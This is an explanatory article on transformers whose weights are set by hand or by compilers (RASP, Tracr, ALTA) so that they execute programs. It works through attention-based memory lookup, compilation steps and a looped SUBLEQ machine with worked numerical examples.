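# Hand-built and looped transformers that execute programs

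## What it means for a transformer to run a program

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices. These normally come from training, in which an optimiser adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good. Some researchers instead start with an algorithm and work out weights that make a transformer carry it out. They do this by hand, with a compiler or, more recently, with an AI agent. Weights set explicitly in this way are called a construction.

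Theorists want constructions because each one shows that the architecture can compute some function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into something a person can follow, want them because the mechanism of a hand-built network is already known. They can check their explanations against that mechanism, which also suggests what to look for in trained networks.

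### The parts

Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, often in constructed models, single symbols. Each token has a numbered position, and the network keeps a vector for each position. This vector starts as an encoding of the token combined with an encoding of its position number. The position encoding is needed because attention in its basic form does not take order into account.

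The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two halves. Attention copies information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part) computes on each position separately. Both add to the vector instead of replacing it:

x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Real models also rescale the vectors between steps, which many constructions leave out or work around. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from some directions of the vector and writes to others, and what it writes stays there until a later layer deletes it. Designers rely heavily on this persistence. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for hand-set weights, explains that each layer usually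 writes only to components that are still zero. The network then resembles a program without branches or loops, in which each line assigns new variables that every later line can read.

The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix. These steps can do a lot of exact arithmetic. For example, the smaller of x and y is x − ReLU(x − y). If p is 0 or 1, and x and y lie between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x + p − 1) + ReLU(y − p) acts as a conditional, giving x when p is 1 and y when p is 0. One MLP can also compute any true-or-false function of a few bits, although the simplest method uses a hidden unit for every possible input. Comparisons are harder because the answer to "Is x greater than zero?" jumps from no to yes, and a ReLU network's output cannot jump. Designers therefore keep values a safe distance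 from the threshold.

A transformer's depth is its number of layers. In a single pass, each layer runs once, in a fixed order, so depth limits how long a chain of dependent steps the pass can compute. A longer chain needs more layers or a way to run the layers again.

### Attention as a memory lookup

An attention head, one of several that work in parallel within a layer, computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the dot product of the first one's query with the second one's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

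weight of position j = exp(λ·score of j) / sum over all k of exp(λ·score of k),

and the head returns the average of the values under those weights. The factor λ sets the sharpness. Designers control it by making the queries larger or smaller.

With the right keys, attention can read from memory. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) numbers the positions in binary and writes each bit as −1 or +1, so four memory cells need two bits. Suppose cells 0 to 3 hold 3, 8, 5 and 1. A position that reads cell 2 has the query (+1, −1).

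| Cell | Key (address) | Stored value | Score | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1) | 3 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | (−1, +1) | 8 | −2 | 0.014 | below 0.00001 |
| 2 | (+1, −1) | 5 | 2 | 0.776 | 0.99991 |
| 3 | (+1, +1) | 1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.00005 |

At λ = 1 the head returns 4.41, a blur of all four cells. At λ = 5 it returns 4.9997. In the limit of ever larger λ, which theorists call hard attention, all the weight falls on the best match and the answer is exactly 5. (If several positions tie for best, one common version of hard attention averages them.)

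The same method works for any number of cells n, with addresses of log₂ n bits. The matching address scores log₂ n because every bit multiplies to +1. Each wrong bit lowers the score by 2, so every other address scores less. Giannou and colleagues call λ the temperature, but a higher λ makes the distribution sharper, whereas a higher temperature in a language model makes it flatter.

If the best score, after multiplication by λ, exceeds every other by at least γ, the softmax weights differ from hard attention weights by at most 2n·e^(−γ) in total, where n is the number of memory cells. To keep this error bounded, γ has to grow only with the logarithm of n. For stored bits, Yang and colleagues set γ to ln(8n), which is about 16 for a million cells. The retrieved number is then within 1/4 of the true bit, and an MLP can round it off.

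Binary is one of several ways to encode an address. Giving each cell its own dimension is simpler but needs n dimensions for n cells. A key of (2j, −j²) and a query of (q, 1) give the score 2qj − j², which is highest exactly when j equals q. This key needs only two numbers however large the memory is, but the second grows in magnitude with the square of the address.

A retrieved value can be an address, which the next layer can follow like a pointer. If a designer sets the queries and keys to zero, all scores are equal and the head returns a plain average, which constructions use to count.

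### Three places for the program

"Running a program" describes three quite different arrangements, depending on where the program is.

A transformer's program can be stored in its weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers, into transformer weights. One compiled model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Its input holds only data, so running a different program requires different weights.

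Alternatively, the weights hold an interpreter, and the program is part of the input. Giannou and colleagues compare their input sequence to a punch card, with separate regions for instructions, memory and a scratchpad. In one pass through the layers, the transformer fetches the instruction at the address in the program counter, fetches the data that the instruction refers to, computes, writes the result back and updates the counter. The fetches are lookups of the kind in the table. The output then becomes the next input, which makes this a looped transformer. Because each pass reuses the same layers, longer programs don't need more of them, and the networks in their examples have at most 13. The instruction set can be as small as SUBLEQ, a single instruction that suffices for any program given unbounded memory. The input must be a matrix of vectors in a prescribed layout, rather than ordinary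 text such as a message to a chatbot.

The remaining place is the prompt of an ordinary language model. The model writes out an execution trace, the step-by-step record of the program's run, and every token it writes joins the input for the next one. The growing text serves as the memory. The model can append to it but never erase, so the current value of a variable is the latest entry for it. Yang and colleagues cite a construction by Merrill and Sabharwal that uses attention to find that entry. Text has one advantage over looped vectors, which is that tokens are discrete, whereas a looped state picks up a small error from every soft lookup. The SUBLEQ machine of Giannou and colleagues uses a layer per pass to round these errors away.

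This third arrangement requires relatively little of the model. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that a large trained model can simulate universal computation by writing text, given a system prompt in plain language and a way to keep extending the text. It reports the same result for small models with random, untrained weights, if someone first constructs a suitable codebook to replace natural language. The ability to run any program is therefore very weak evidence of what a model has learned.

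### Four separate questions

Saying that transformers can run a certain program might mean that suitable weights exist, that training finds them, that a particular trained model uses them, or that an analyst inspecting the model could recognise them. People often confuse these claims. Induction, a simple pattern-completion task, is a good example for distinguishing them. If the current token is A, and an earlier A was followed by B, the model should predict B. Two attention heads in successive layers can do this. The first copies each token to the next position, and the second finds the position whose copied token matches the current one and retrieves the token at that position.

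Whether a transformer can perform a given task is a mathematical question, which an explicit construction or a proof can answer. Yang and colleagues include induction among their worked examples, and they cite a proof that no single-layer transformer of fixed size can do induction at every input length. No number of failed experiments could establish that. But the value of an existence proof depends on its assumptions. Many constructions let the numerical precision, the position encodings or even the weights depend on the length of the input. With no limit on that dependence, a transformer could "decide" problems that no computer can decide.

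None of this concerns training. Lindner and colleagues write that their compiled models are weights that "could, in principle, be learned", but this is still a claim that such weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states more directly that its constructions bound what transformers can express and guarantee nothing about learning. One of these constructions covers a class of tasks on which transformers are known to train badly.

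In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on 19 tasks to see which solutions training finds. The models learned induction, and in 5 of 27 architectural configurations they still solved it on inputs eight times longer than any in training. Transformers can express a solution to two chained inductions, where the second lookup starts from the result of the first, but the trained models solved this task only at the shortest input length. They never solved three chained inductions. A success shows that training can find a solution in that set-up, while a failure is weaker evidence that it can't. On one bracket-matching task, only one of five random seeds, in one of the 27 configurations, generalised to the full test length, so a slightly smaller search could have missed it.

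Theorems about training would provide stronger evidence, but few exist. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, give preliminary bounds on how many examples it takes to learn one family of constructions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Flipping a bit always changes parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd. The paper therefore concludes that training cannot produce a transformer that computes parity at those lengths, even though constructions for parity exist.

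A successfully trained model may still solve its task in a way that no designer thought of, and good outputs alone cannot rule that out. An analyst therefore looks inside the model and proposes a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a part of the network's computational graph, consisting of components and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. The analyst tests this hypothesis by causal intervention, changing an internal activation and checking whether the output depends on it as predicted. If a model really performs the four-cell lookup, then swapping the query (+1, −1) for (−1, +1) in the middle of a run should change the answer from 5 to 8, and overwriting the contents of cell 3 should change nothing. Detecting the address in the residual stream is weaker evidence, because later layers may not use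 it. Elhage and colleagues took apart small trained attention-only models and did find a mechanism for induction, called induction heads, but only in models with at least two layers.

An analyst can also miss a mechanism that is there. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no preferred axes. If it is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the network behaves exactly as before. Randomly rotating a hand-built transformer in this way, starting from one with a labelled component for each variable, would produce a network that runs the same program with every variable spread across every component. Whether anyone would recognise the program depends on the analyst's methods as much as on the network.

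Compiled models allow a direct test of those methods, and Lindner and colleagues proposed them for this purpose. Researchers can apply a method to a network with a known mechanism and compare the resulting explanation with that mechanism. In general, though, it can be unclear which explanation is the true one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, several algorithms passed tests of causal alignment with the same network, and a single algorithm aligned with different parts of it. An intervention with the predicted result therefore supports a hypothesis, but rival hypotheses may pass the same test. With a compiled model, researchers at least have a record of which program was compiled.

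## Programs compiled into weights: RASP, Tracr and ALTA

Most compiled models begin as a program in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), the language that the Tracr compiler takes as input. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP because transformers lacked the kind of simple abstract machine that finite automata provide for reasoning about recurrent networks. "Restricted access" refers to the limits on how information can move through a transformer. A RASP program determines how many layers and attention heads are enough to run it, but Weiss and colleagues did not work out the weights. Tracr computes them, and ALTA, a later language with its own compiler, adds loops.

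### The operations of RASP

Every variable in a RASP program holds a sequence of values, one for each input token. Weiss and colleagues call such a variable an s-op, for "sequence operator", though strictly an s-op is the function that produces these values from the input. S-ops correspond to the contents of the residual stream, and the operations on them correspond to the other parts of the network.

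| RASP | What it does | Example on "hey" | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokens, indices | Give the input and the position numbers | h, e, y and 0, 1, 2 | Input embeddings |
| Elementwise operations | Compute at each position from the values there | indices + 1 is 1, 2, 3 | MLP |
| select | Compares every key with every query and marks the pairs that meet a condition | select(indices, indices, <) marks all earlier positions | Attention pattern |
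| aggregate | Averages the values at the marked positions | With that selector, indices + 1 becomes 0, 1, 1.5 | Weighted average in a head |
| selector_width | Counts the marked positions | With that selector, 0, 1, 2 | One or two heads and an MLP |

The select operation takes the keys, the queries and a comparison, in that order, and returns a selector, which is an n × n matrix with a row for each query and a column for each key. In the aggregate example, position 2 averages the values 1 and 2 from the positions before it and gets 1.5. Position 0 has nothing before it, so it gets a default value of 0.

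Aggregate weights all marked positions equally when it averages their values, so select and aggregate together behave like hard attention in which ties share the weight. If only one position in a row is marked, aggregate copies its value unchanged, so programs can also move values that can't be averaged, such as letters.

### Two programs by hand

To reverse a sequence, each position needs the token that is equally far from the other end:

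```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", the keys are 0, 1, 2 and the queries are 2, 1, 0. The selector marks each pair in which the key equals the query.

| Query position | Query | h (key 0) | e (key 1) | y (key 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | y |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | e |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | h |

The program also uses the length of the input, which the network has to compute. Teaching slides for the language, also titled *Thinking Like Transformers* (2025), explain how to do this with an attention head and an MLP. Position 0 sends a 1 to the head and all the others send 0. The head averages these values, giving 1/n for an input of length n, and the MLP inverts the result. For "hey", the head returns 1/3 and the MLP turns that into 3. Having every position send a 1 would fail because attention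 averages instead of summing, so the head would return 1 for every input.

The histogram program, which gives each token the number of times it occurs, relies on the same inversion. It consists of a selector that marks identical tokens, select(tokens, tokens, ==), and a call to selector_width. For "hello" the selector is:

| Query | h | e | l | l | o | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
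| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column holds the answer (1, 1, 2, 2, 1), but a head cannot add up a row. So selector_width first marks position 0 in every row where it is not already marked. Again, only position 0 sends a 1. A row with w marks now returns 1/w, so inverting this and subtracting 1 gives the number of marks outside position 0. A second head checks whether the original selector had marked position 0, and if it had, the program adds 1 back.

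| Position | Marks, with position 0 included | Average | Inverted, minus 1 | Correction | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (h) | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 (e) | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (l) | 0, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 (l) | 0, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 (o) | 0, 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If every input begins with a special start token, no letter matches that token, so the correction is unnecessary and one head is enough. Weiss and colleagues suggest that trained transformers may use separator tokens for counting in a similar way.

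### From dependencies to layers and heads

Each aggregate in a program becomes an attention head, which must be in a later layer than everything it depends on. An elementwise operation goes into the MLP of the earliest layer where its inputs are available. Two aggregates in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector.

In the reverse program, the head that measures the length uses only the position numbers, so it can go in layer 1. The MLP of layer 1 inverts the average and computes length − indices − 1. Flip uses that result as its query, so the head that moves the tokens must go in layer 2. Reverse takes two layers with one head each. The histogram's two heads depend only on the input, so they fit in a single layer. The double histogram, a harder task, counts for each token how many distinct tokens occur equally often. With a start token, it takes two layers and three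 heads. Layer 1 computes the ordinary histogram and marks the first occurrence of each token, and layer 2 counts the marked tokens that have the same frequency.

These sizes are upper bounds on what a task needs, because a smaller program may exist. For example, the teaching slides also include a two-layer program for computing length. In the first layer, each position looks for a successor, which identifies the last position. In the second, every position reads the last position's index. The inverted average computes length in one layer.

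The bounds also depend on a generous assumption about MLPs. RASP permits any elementwise function because a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function. On paper, this makes a single layer enough for every task. For example, a program can multiply each digit of its input by 10 to the power of its position, average over all positions, and multiply by the length, which turns the input 3, 1, 4 into the single number 413. One elementwise function could then compute anything from that number. A real MLP might need an enormous number of hidden units and very precise inputs to do this, and RASP's layer counts reflect neither requirement. The counts are more informative for ordinary programs. Transformers that Weiss and colleagues trained at the predicted sizes reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of eight tasks.

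RASP has no loops whose number of steps depends on the input. A transformer has the same number of layers for ten tokens as for a thousand, so a compiler could not turn such a loop into a fixed architecture. A programmer can repeat a step three times by writing it three times, which may take three layers. Tasks that look sequential often need a parallel solution. Textbook sorting algorithms, for instance, move items step by step, but a RASP program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token and moves each one straight to the position given by its count. For 3, 5, 4, 2 the counts are 1, 3, 2, 0, which puts the numbers in order. The program breaks ties by position and needs two layers.

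Some variants of RASP match transformers exactly. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite a theorem that C-RASP programs of depth k define the same formal languages that fixed-precision transformers of depth k recognise.

### How Tracr produces the weights

The main example of Lindner and colleagues is the program for the fraction of tokens so far that are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
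frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles the program in six steps. The first builds a dependency graph, in which is_x depends on the tokens, prevs depends on the position numbers, and frac_prevs depends on both is_x and prevs.

In the second step, Tracr works out every value that each s-op could take. The user must specify the vocabulary and maximum length beforehand, so each s-op has a finite number of possible values. With the tokens x and y and at most three positions, is_x can be 0 or 1, and frac_prevs can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The compiler sometimes includes values that never occur, which makes the model larger but doesn't affect its correctness.

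Tracr needs the value sets because it stores most variables in categorical form, with one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0. The programmer can instead make a variable numerical, so that a single dimension holds the number itself. Averages need the numerical form, so is_x and frac_prevs are numerical in this program.

The third step turns each operation into a block of weights. An elementwise operation on categorical variables becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. For is_x, the table returns 1 when the token is x and 0 otherwise. If an operation has two categorical inputs, the table has an entry for every pair of values. For numerical inputs, the MLP divides the number line into buckets around the values that can occur and assigns an output to each bucket.

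Tracr compiles a select and its aggregate into an attention head. The head's attention score is the product of the query vector, a matrix and the key vector. Because the query and key are categorical, this product equals one entry of the matrix, so Tracr can write the selector's condition directly into the weights. For prevs, it puts a 1 wherever the key's position is at or before the query's, and a 0 elsewhere. A second matrix takes the is_x values that the head reads and copies them into the dimension for frac_prevs.

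A row of a selector can be empty, but softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must read from somewhere. Tracr therefore requires a start token at the beginning of every input and gives it a score of 1/2. It multiplies all scores by 100, so marked positions score 100, the start token 50 and unmarked positions 0. If a row has any marks, the start token's weight is about 2 × 10⁻²² of a marked position's, which is too small to matter. In an empty row, the start token gets practically all the weight.

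The start token also lets Tracr count with one attention head and the MLP that follows it. To compute selector_width, the number of marked positions in a row, Tracr gives the start token the same attention score as a marked position. The start token has value 1 and all other tokens have value 0, so the head returns 1/(1 + w) for a row with w marked positions. The MLP then recovers w.

In the fourth step, Tracr assigns each block to a layer based on the longest chain of dependencies leading to it, along with some further heuristics. The result is correct but not always as small as possible. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP sublayers, starting with attention, but this program needs an MLP first. The first attention sublayer therefore does nothing, the first MLP computes is_x, the second attention sublayer computes frac_prevs, and the last MLP does nothing.

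The fifth step lays out the residual stream. Every variable gets dimensions of its own and keeps them from the first layer to the last, even if only one layer uses them. In the version of frac_prevs that Lindner and colleagues display, the stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold input embeddings:

| Dimensions | Contents |
|---|---|
| 5 | Position number, from 0 to 4 |
| 6 | Token: a, b, c, x, the start token or a padding token |
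| 1 | The constant 1 |
| 1 | is_x |
| 1 | frac_prevs |

Up to this point, the model is represented in Craft, a small library for matrices with named dimensions, which Lindner and colleagues compare to assembly language. The sixth step merges blocks that share a layer, splits each head's two matrices into the usual query, key, value and output matrices, and copies everything into a standard transformer. Given the start token followed by x, a, c, x, the finished model writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into is_x and then 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into frac_prevs.

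Two programs for the same task can compile into different networks, because the mechanism depends on the program as well as the task. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, while the other tests separately whether the previous token is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results.

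### What Tracr rules out

Tracr accepts only part of RASP. In particular, programs cannot freely combine selectors with "and" and "or". Suppose selectors A and B each give a score of 1 to the pairs they mark, and a head adds the scores. Pairs marked by both score 2, pairs marked by only one score 1, and the rest score 0. This works for "and", because sharp attention puts all the weight on the 2s, and a start token with a score of 1.5 takes the weight in rows without a 2. For "or", the 1s and 2s should get equal weight. But multiplying the scores by 100 to sharpen attention turns them into 100 and 200, so pairs marked by both selectors get almost all the weight.

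Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from some very limited kinds of condition, no attention matrix can compute "or" for two selectors that read from separate variables. Tracr therefore supports such combinations only when both selectors use the same keys and queries.

An earlier MLP can get around the restriction by merging two variables into one whose values are pairs, so that one selector can test both halves. The merged variable needs a dimension for each possible pair, so two variables with 10 possible values each require 100 dimensions. DeepMind's (2022) program library for Tracr includes a warning that functions of many variables may lead to very large models for this reason.

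Some programs can avoid the combination. The original RASP sort uses "and" and "or" to break ties between equal keys. DeepMind's version instead adds a small fraction of the position number to each key. With a maximum length of five, the input 2, 4, 1, 2 becomes 2, 4.2, 1.4, 2.6, which has no ties. After a few changes of this kind, Lindner and colleagues could compile programs for every task in the original RASP paper.

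In RASP, every position can attend to every other, while in most language models a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Tracr can compile programs for that setting too, but some then compute something different. The length program, for example, no longer works because it has to attend to later tokens.

Compiled models also leave out layer normalisation, the rescaling between steps, which would make each variable's stored value depend on the size of the others. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists this omission among several mismatches between Tracr's assumptions and current language models. Many current models also encode positions by rotating queries and keys rather than by adding position numbers to the input, and their MLPs have no added constants. The lack of constants seems the least serious mismatch, because Tracr can take its constants from the dimension that always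 holds 1, although normalisation would rescale that dimension too.

### Loops in ALTA

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) present ALTA ("A Language for Transformer Analysis"), whose programs can loop. Its compiler produces a looped transformer, in which each pass counts as one layer. If a program includes a stopping condition, the network is a Universal Transformer, an existing architecture in which the number of layers depends on the input.

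An ALTA program defines variables, attention heads and a function for the MLP. The program below, slightly simplified from ALTA's Python syntax, computes the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. The variable i is the position number.

```
# variables and their starting values
parity   = input bit
done     = 1 if i == 0 else 0
idx      = i
idx_left = max(0, i - 1)

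# attention heads: query, key, value
parity_left = qkv(idx_left, idx, parity)
done_left   = qkv(idx_left, idx, done)

# MLP function
if not done and done_left:
    parity = parity_left XOR parity
    done   = 1

# output parity; halt when done == 1
```

The two heads fetch the left neighbour's parity and its done flag. If the neighbour is done and the current position is not, the MLP combines the two parities with XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For the input 1, 0, 1 the program needs two passes:

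| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | parity 1, done | parity 0 | parity 1 |
| After pass 1 | parity 1, done | parity 1, done | parity 1 |
| After pass 2 | parity 1, done | parity 1, done | parity 0, done |

The last position ends with parity 0, which is correct for an input with two ones. Every position performs the same computation on each pass, but the done flags allow only one position to change at a time. An input of N bits takes N − 1 passes. In RASP, this algorithm would need a separate program for every input length.

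ALTA's compiler converts the MLP function into a list of transition rules, seven for this program. One rule sets parity to 0 if done is 0, done_left is 1, parity_left is 1 and parity is 1. Each rule takes one hidden unit. This rule's unit adds 1 for every condition that holds and subtracts 3, one less than the number of conditions, so its total is 1 if all four hold and 0 or less otherwise. The activation function clips the total to between 0 and 1. When the rule applies, the unit's output subtracts 1 from the dimension for "parity is 1" and adds 1 to the dimension for "parity is 0", which overwrites the old value.

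Four of the seven rules only erase the values that the attention heads fetched. A looped model has to erase them because attention adds its output to the residual stream, so the next pass would otherwise add the new value to the old one. Tracr's models need no such rules because each layer writes to its own dimensions.

Rules can take far fewer hidden units than lookup tables. To check whether five letters spell one of 1,000 known words, a lookup table needs an entry for each of the 26⁵ (nearly 12 million) combinations, while a list of rules needs only one rule per word. Shaw and colleagues rely on this saving in their largest example, a program for SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program parses the command into a tree and then reads the actions off the tree. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, yet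 the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The compiled model solves every example in the dataset, although the longest ones take up to 512 layers.

Another ALTA program adds two whole numbers in N + 2 layers, where N is the number of digits in the larger one. The compiled model made no errors on sampled numbers of up to 50 digits. ALTA can also express an interpreter for SUBLEQ.

The parity program above can number positions only up to a maximum that the programmer sets before compiling. Shaw and colleagues avoid this limit in a second version, where each head reads from "one position to the left" instead of looking up a number. The same weights then handle inputs of any length, if the network can run enough layers. Their third parity program takes only one layer. It counts the ones and looks up whether the count is odd, but it needs rules for every possible count.

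ALTA also has an interpreter that runs programs symbolically. Unlike RASP's interpreter, it records the value of every variable at every position before and after each attention and MLP step, in the same order as the compiled transformer computes them. Programmers can use it to debug a program before compiling it, and the compiled model should match the interpreter up to numerical error. Shaw and colleagues also use the recorded traces as training data, and prove a theorem about when a training set leaves some of a program's rules undetermined.

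### What the languages cannot express

In RASP, a position is either selected or not, and all selected positions count equally. Real attention can give one position slightly more weight than another, or pick the position with the highest score. Weiss and colleagues illustrate the gap with a program that checks whether two types of bracket match. Ideally, the program would match each closing bracket directly to the latest earlier opening bracket at the same depth, but RASP cannot express "latest" in one selection. Their plain RASP program first numbers the brackets at each depth and takes four layers. It would take three with a hypothetical extra operation, select_best.

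Tracr also has this limitation, along with others. Keys and queries must be categorical, so a head cannot compare two numerical variables directly. A head can fetch a categorical value only if it reads from a single position, because the average of "a" and "b" is not a token.

ALTA removes the limit on the number of steps but restricts attention more than RASP does. Its heads can test only whether a key equals the query or, if the query is a set, whether the key belongs to it. For example, position 2 can read every position up to its own by using the set {0, 1, 2} as its query. This still allows any pattern of marks, as long as the program can prepare the right sets. ALTA also has no start token for a head to attend to when it finds no match. The head's output is then undefined, and the interpreter raises an error if the program later uses it. Programs can use numerical variables, but the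 MLP rounds them to a list of values that the programmer must supply, and the final output must be categorical.

None of these languages can describe a probability distribution over the next token, which is what a language model produces. Lindner and colleagues point out that circuits in real models often consist of components that make certain tokens somewhat more or less likely, and a RASP program cannot represent this. They do not expect anyone to compile a full language model. Short programs may still describe some small trained networks well. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered simple RASP programs from small transformers that had learned to handle longer inputs than those in training.

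## A looped transformer that executes machine instructions

Tracr and ALTA normally produce separate weights for each program. The looped transformer that Giannou and colleagues built by hand instead takes its program as part of the input and executes one instruction in each pass through its layers.

The machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ ("subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero"), which takes three addresses:

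```
SUBLEQ(a, b, c):
    mem[b] = mem[b] - mem[a]
    if mem[b] <= 0: go to instruction c
    else: go to the next instruction
```

Programs in such a small language are long and awkward, but the network has to implement only one operation.

### The state matrix

The machine's input is a matrix in which each column is the residual stream at one position. It has three regions:

| Columns | Contents |
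|---|---|
| Scratchpad | The program counter, the current instruction and the numbers it works on |
| Memory | One integer per column, in N bits |
| Commands | One instruction per column, as three addresses |

Every bit is −1 or +1, and addresses use the same binary code as the earlier four-cell lookup. In a matrix with n columns, an address takes log₂ n bits and an instruction takes 3 log₂ n. The program counter and the addresses inside instructions also use this code, so an attention head can compare them directly with the columns' addresses. Another row holds an indicator that is 1 in the scratchpad and 0 elsewhere.

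For n columns and N-bit integers, the matrix has 8 log₂ n + 3N + 1 rows, or 105 rows for 1,024 columns and 8-bit integers. Doubling the number of columns adds one bit to every address and eight rows to the matrix. The construction therefore gives a different machine for each memory size and integer length.

The transformer represents integers in two's complement, the usual way computers represent negative numbers. The top bit is 1 for negative numbers, and negating a number means flipping all its bits and adding 1. In four bits, 3 is 0011. Flipping the bits gives 1100, and adding 1 gives 1101, which is −3.

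### Reading and writing

The machine has to copy data from memory to the scratchpad and back. Giannou and colleagues use the same kind of attention head for both directions.

The head computes each column's query and key identically, by adding the rows that hold the scratchpad's pointer to the rows that hold the column's own address. The scratchpad column has only a pointer and each memory column has only an address, so if the pointer is the address of cell i, the scratchpad column and cell i have the same key. Each column's query then scores equally on both keys, so softmax gives both a weight of 1/2, and the head writes the average of their two values to temporary rows in both columns.

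Suppose the scratchpad holds 3 and the cell holds 5, so that both columns receive 4. Either column can now work out the other's value by doubling the average and subtracting its own value. In the scratchpad this gives 2·4 − 3 = 5, and in the cell it gives 2·4 − 5 = 3. The MLP makes this change only in the scratchpad for a read, and only in memory for a write. If v is the column's own value, u the average, b the indicator and C a large constant, a read is

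v ← v + ReLU(2u − 2v − C(1 − b)) − ReLU(2v − 2u − C(1 − b)).

In the scratchpad, b is 1, so C drops out and the two ReLU terms together add 2u − 2v. Everywhere else, C makes the inputs to both ReLUs negative, so v doesn't change. A write uses Cb instead of C(1 − b), so the scratchpad stays fixed and the other columns can change. Memory cells that the pointer doesn't select match only themselves, so their average equals their own value and they stay the same.

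A read or a write therefore takes one layer and one head. With hard attention, the copy is exact. With softmax, Giannou and colleagues show that the error stays below ε if the sharpness λ exceeds ln(Gdn³/ε), where d is the number of rows, n is the number of columns and G is the maximum size of an entry. For the matrix with d = 105 and n = 1,024, the threshold is about 28 when G = 1 and ε = 0.1.

### One instruction in ten layers

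Adding two numbers shows the machine at work. SUBLEQ can only subtract, so a program adds a to b by subtracting the negative of a. It needs a spare cell Z that starts at zero:

```
1: SUBLEQ(a, Z, 2)
2: SUBLEQ(Z, b, 3)
3: SUBLEQ(Z, Z, 4)
```

Each instruction names the following line as its jump target, so execution continues there whether or not the machine jumps. With a = 3 and b = 5, the memory changes as follows:

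| After instruction | a | b | Z | Result at most 0? | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 0 | | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | −3 | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | −3 | No | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 | Yes | 4 |

The third instruction subtracts Z from itself, which clears it for later use. The integers need at least five bits, because the largest four-bit integer is 7.

The network takes one pass, or ten layers, for each line. In the first pass, the layers do the following:

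| Layer | Operation | Result for SUBLEQ(a, Z, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the instruction at the program counter | The addresses of a, Z and line 2 |
| 2 | Read both operands, with one head for each | 00011 (3) and 00000 (0) |
| 3 | Flip the bits of the first operand | 11100 |
| 4 | Add 1 | 11101 (−3) |
| 5 | Add the second operand | 11101 (−3) |
| 6 | Write the result to memory | Z is now −3 |
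| 7 | Check whether the result is at most 0 | Yes, so the flag is 1 |
| 8–9 | Add 1 to the counter and choose the next address | Line 2 |
| 10 | Round every bit | No visible change |

Only layers 1, 2 and 6 use attention. The other seven set their value matrices to zero, which leaves just the MLPs.

Addition takes a single layer because the MLP computes each bit of the sum separately, instead of moving carries from right to left one digit at a time as in addition by hand. To find the bit worth 4, for example, it reads the three lowest bits of each input as a number and adds the two numbers. The total is at most 14, and the bit worth 4 is on if the total is between 4 and 7 or at least 12. Checking this means comparing the total with three thresholds, 4, 8 and 12. If t is the total minus the threshold, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 when t is at least 0 and 0 when t is negative, so each comparison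 takes two ReLUs and each bit takes six.

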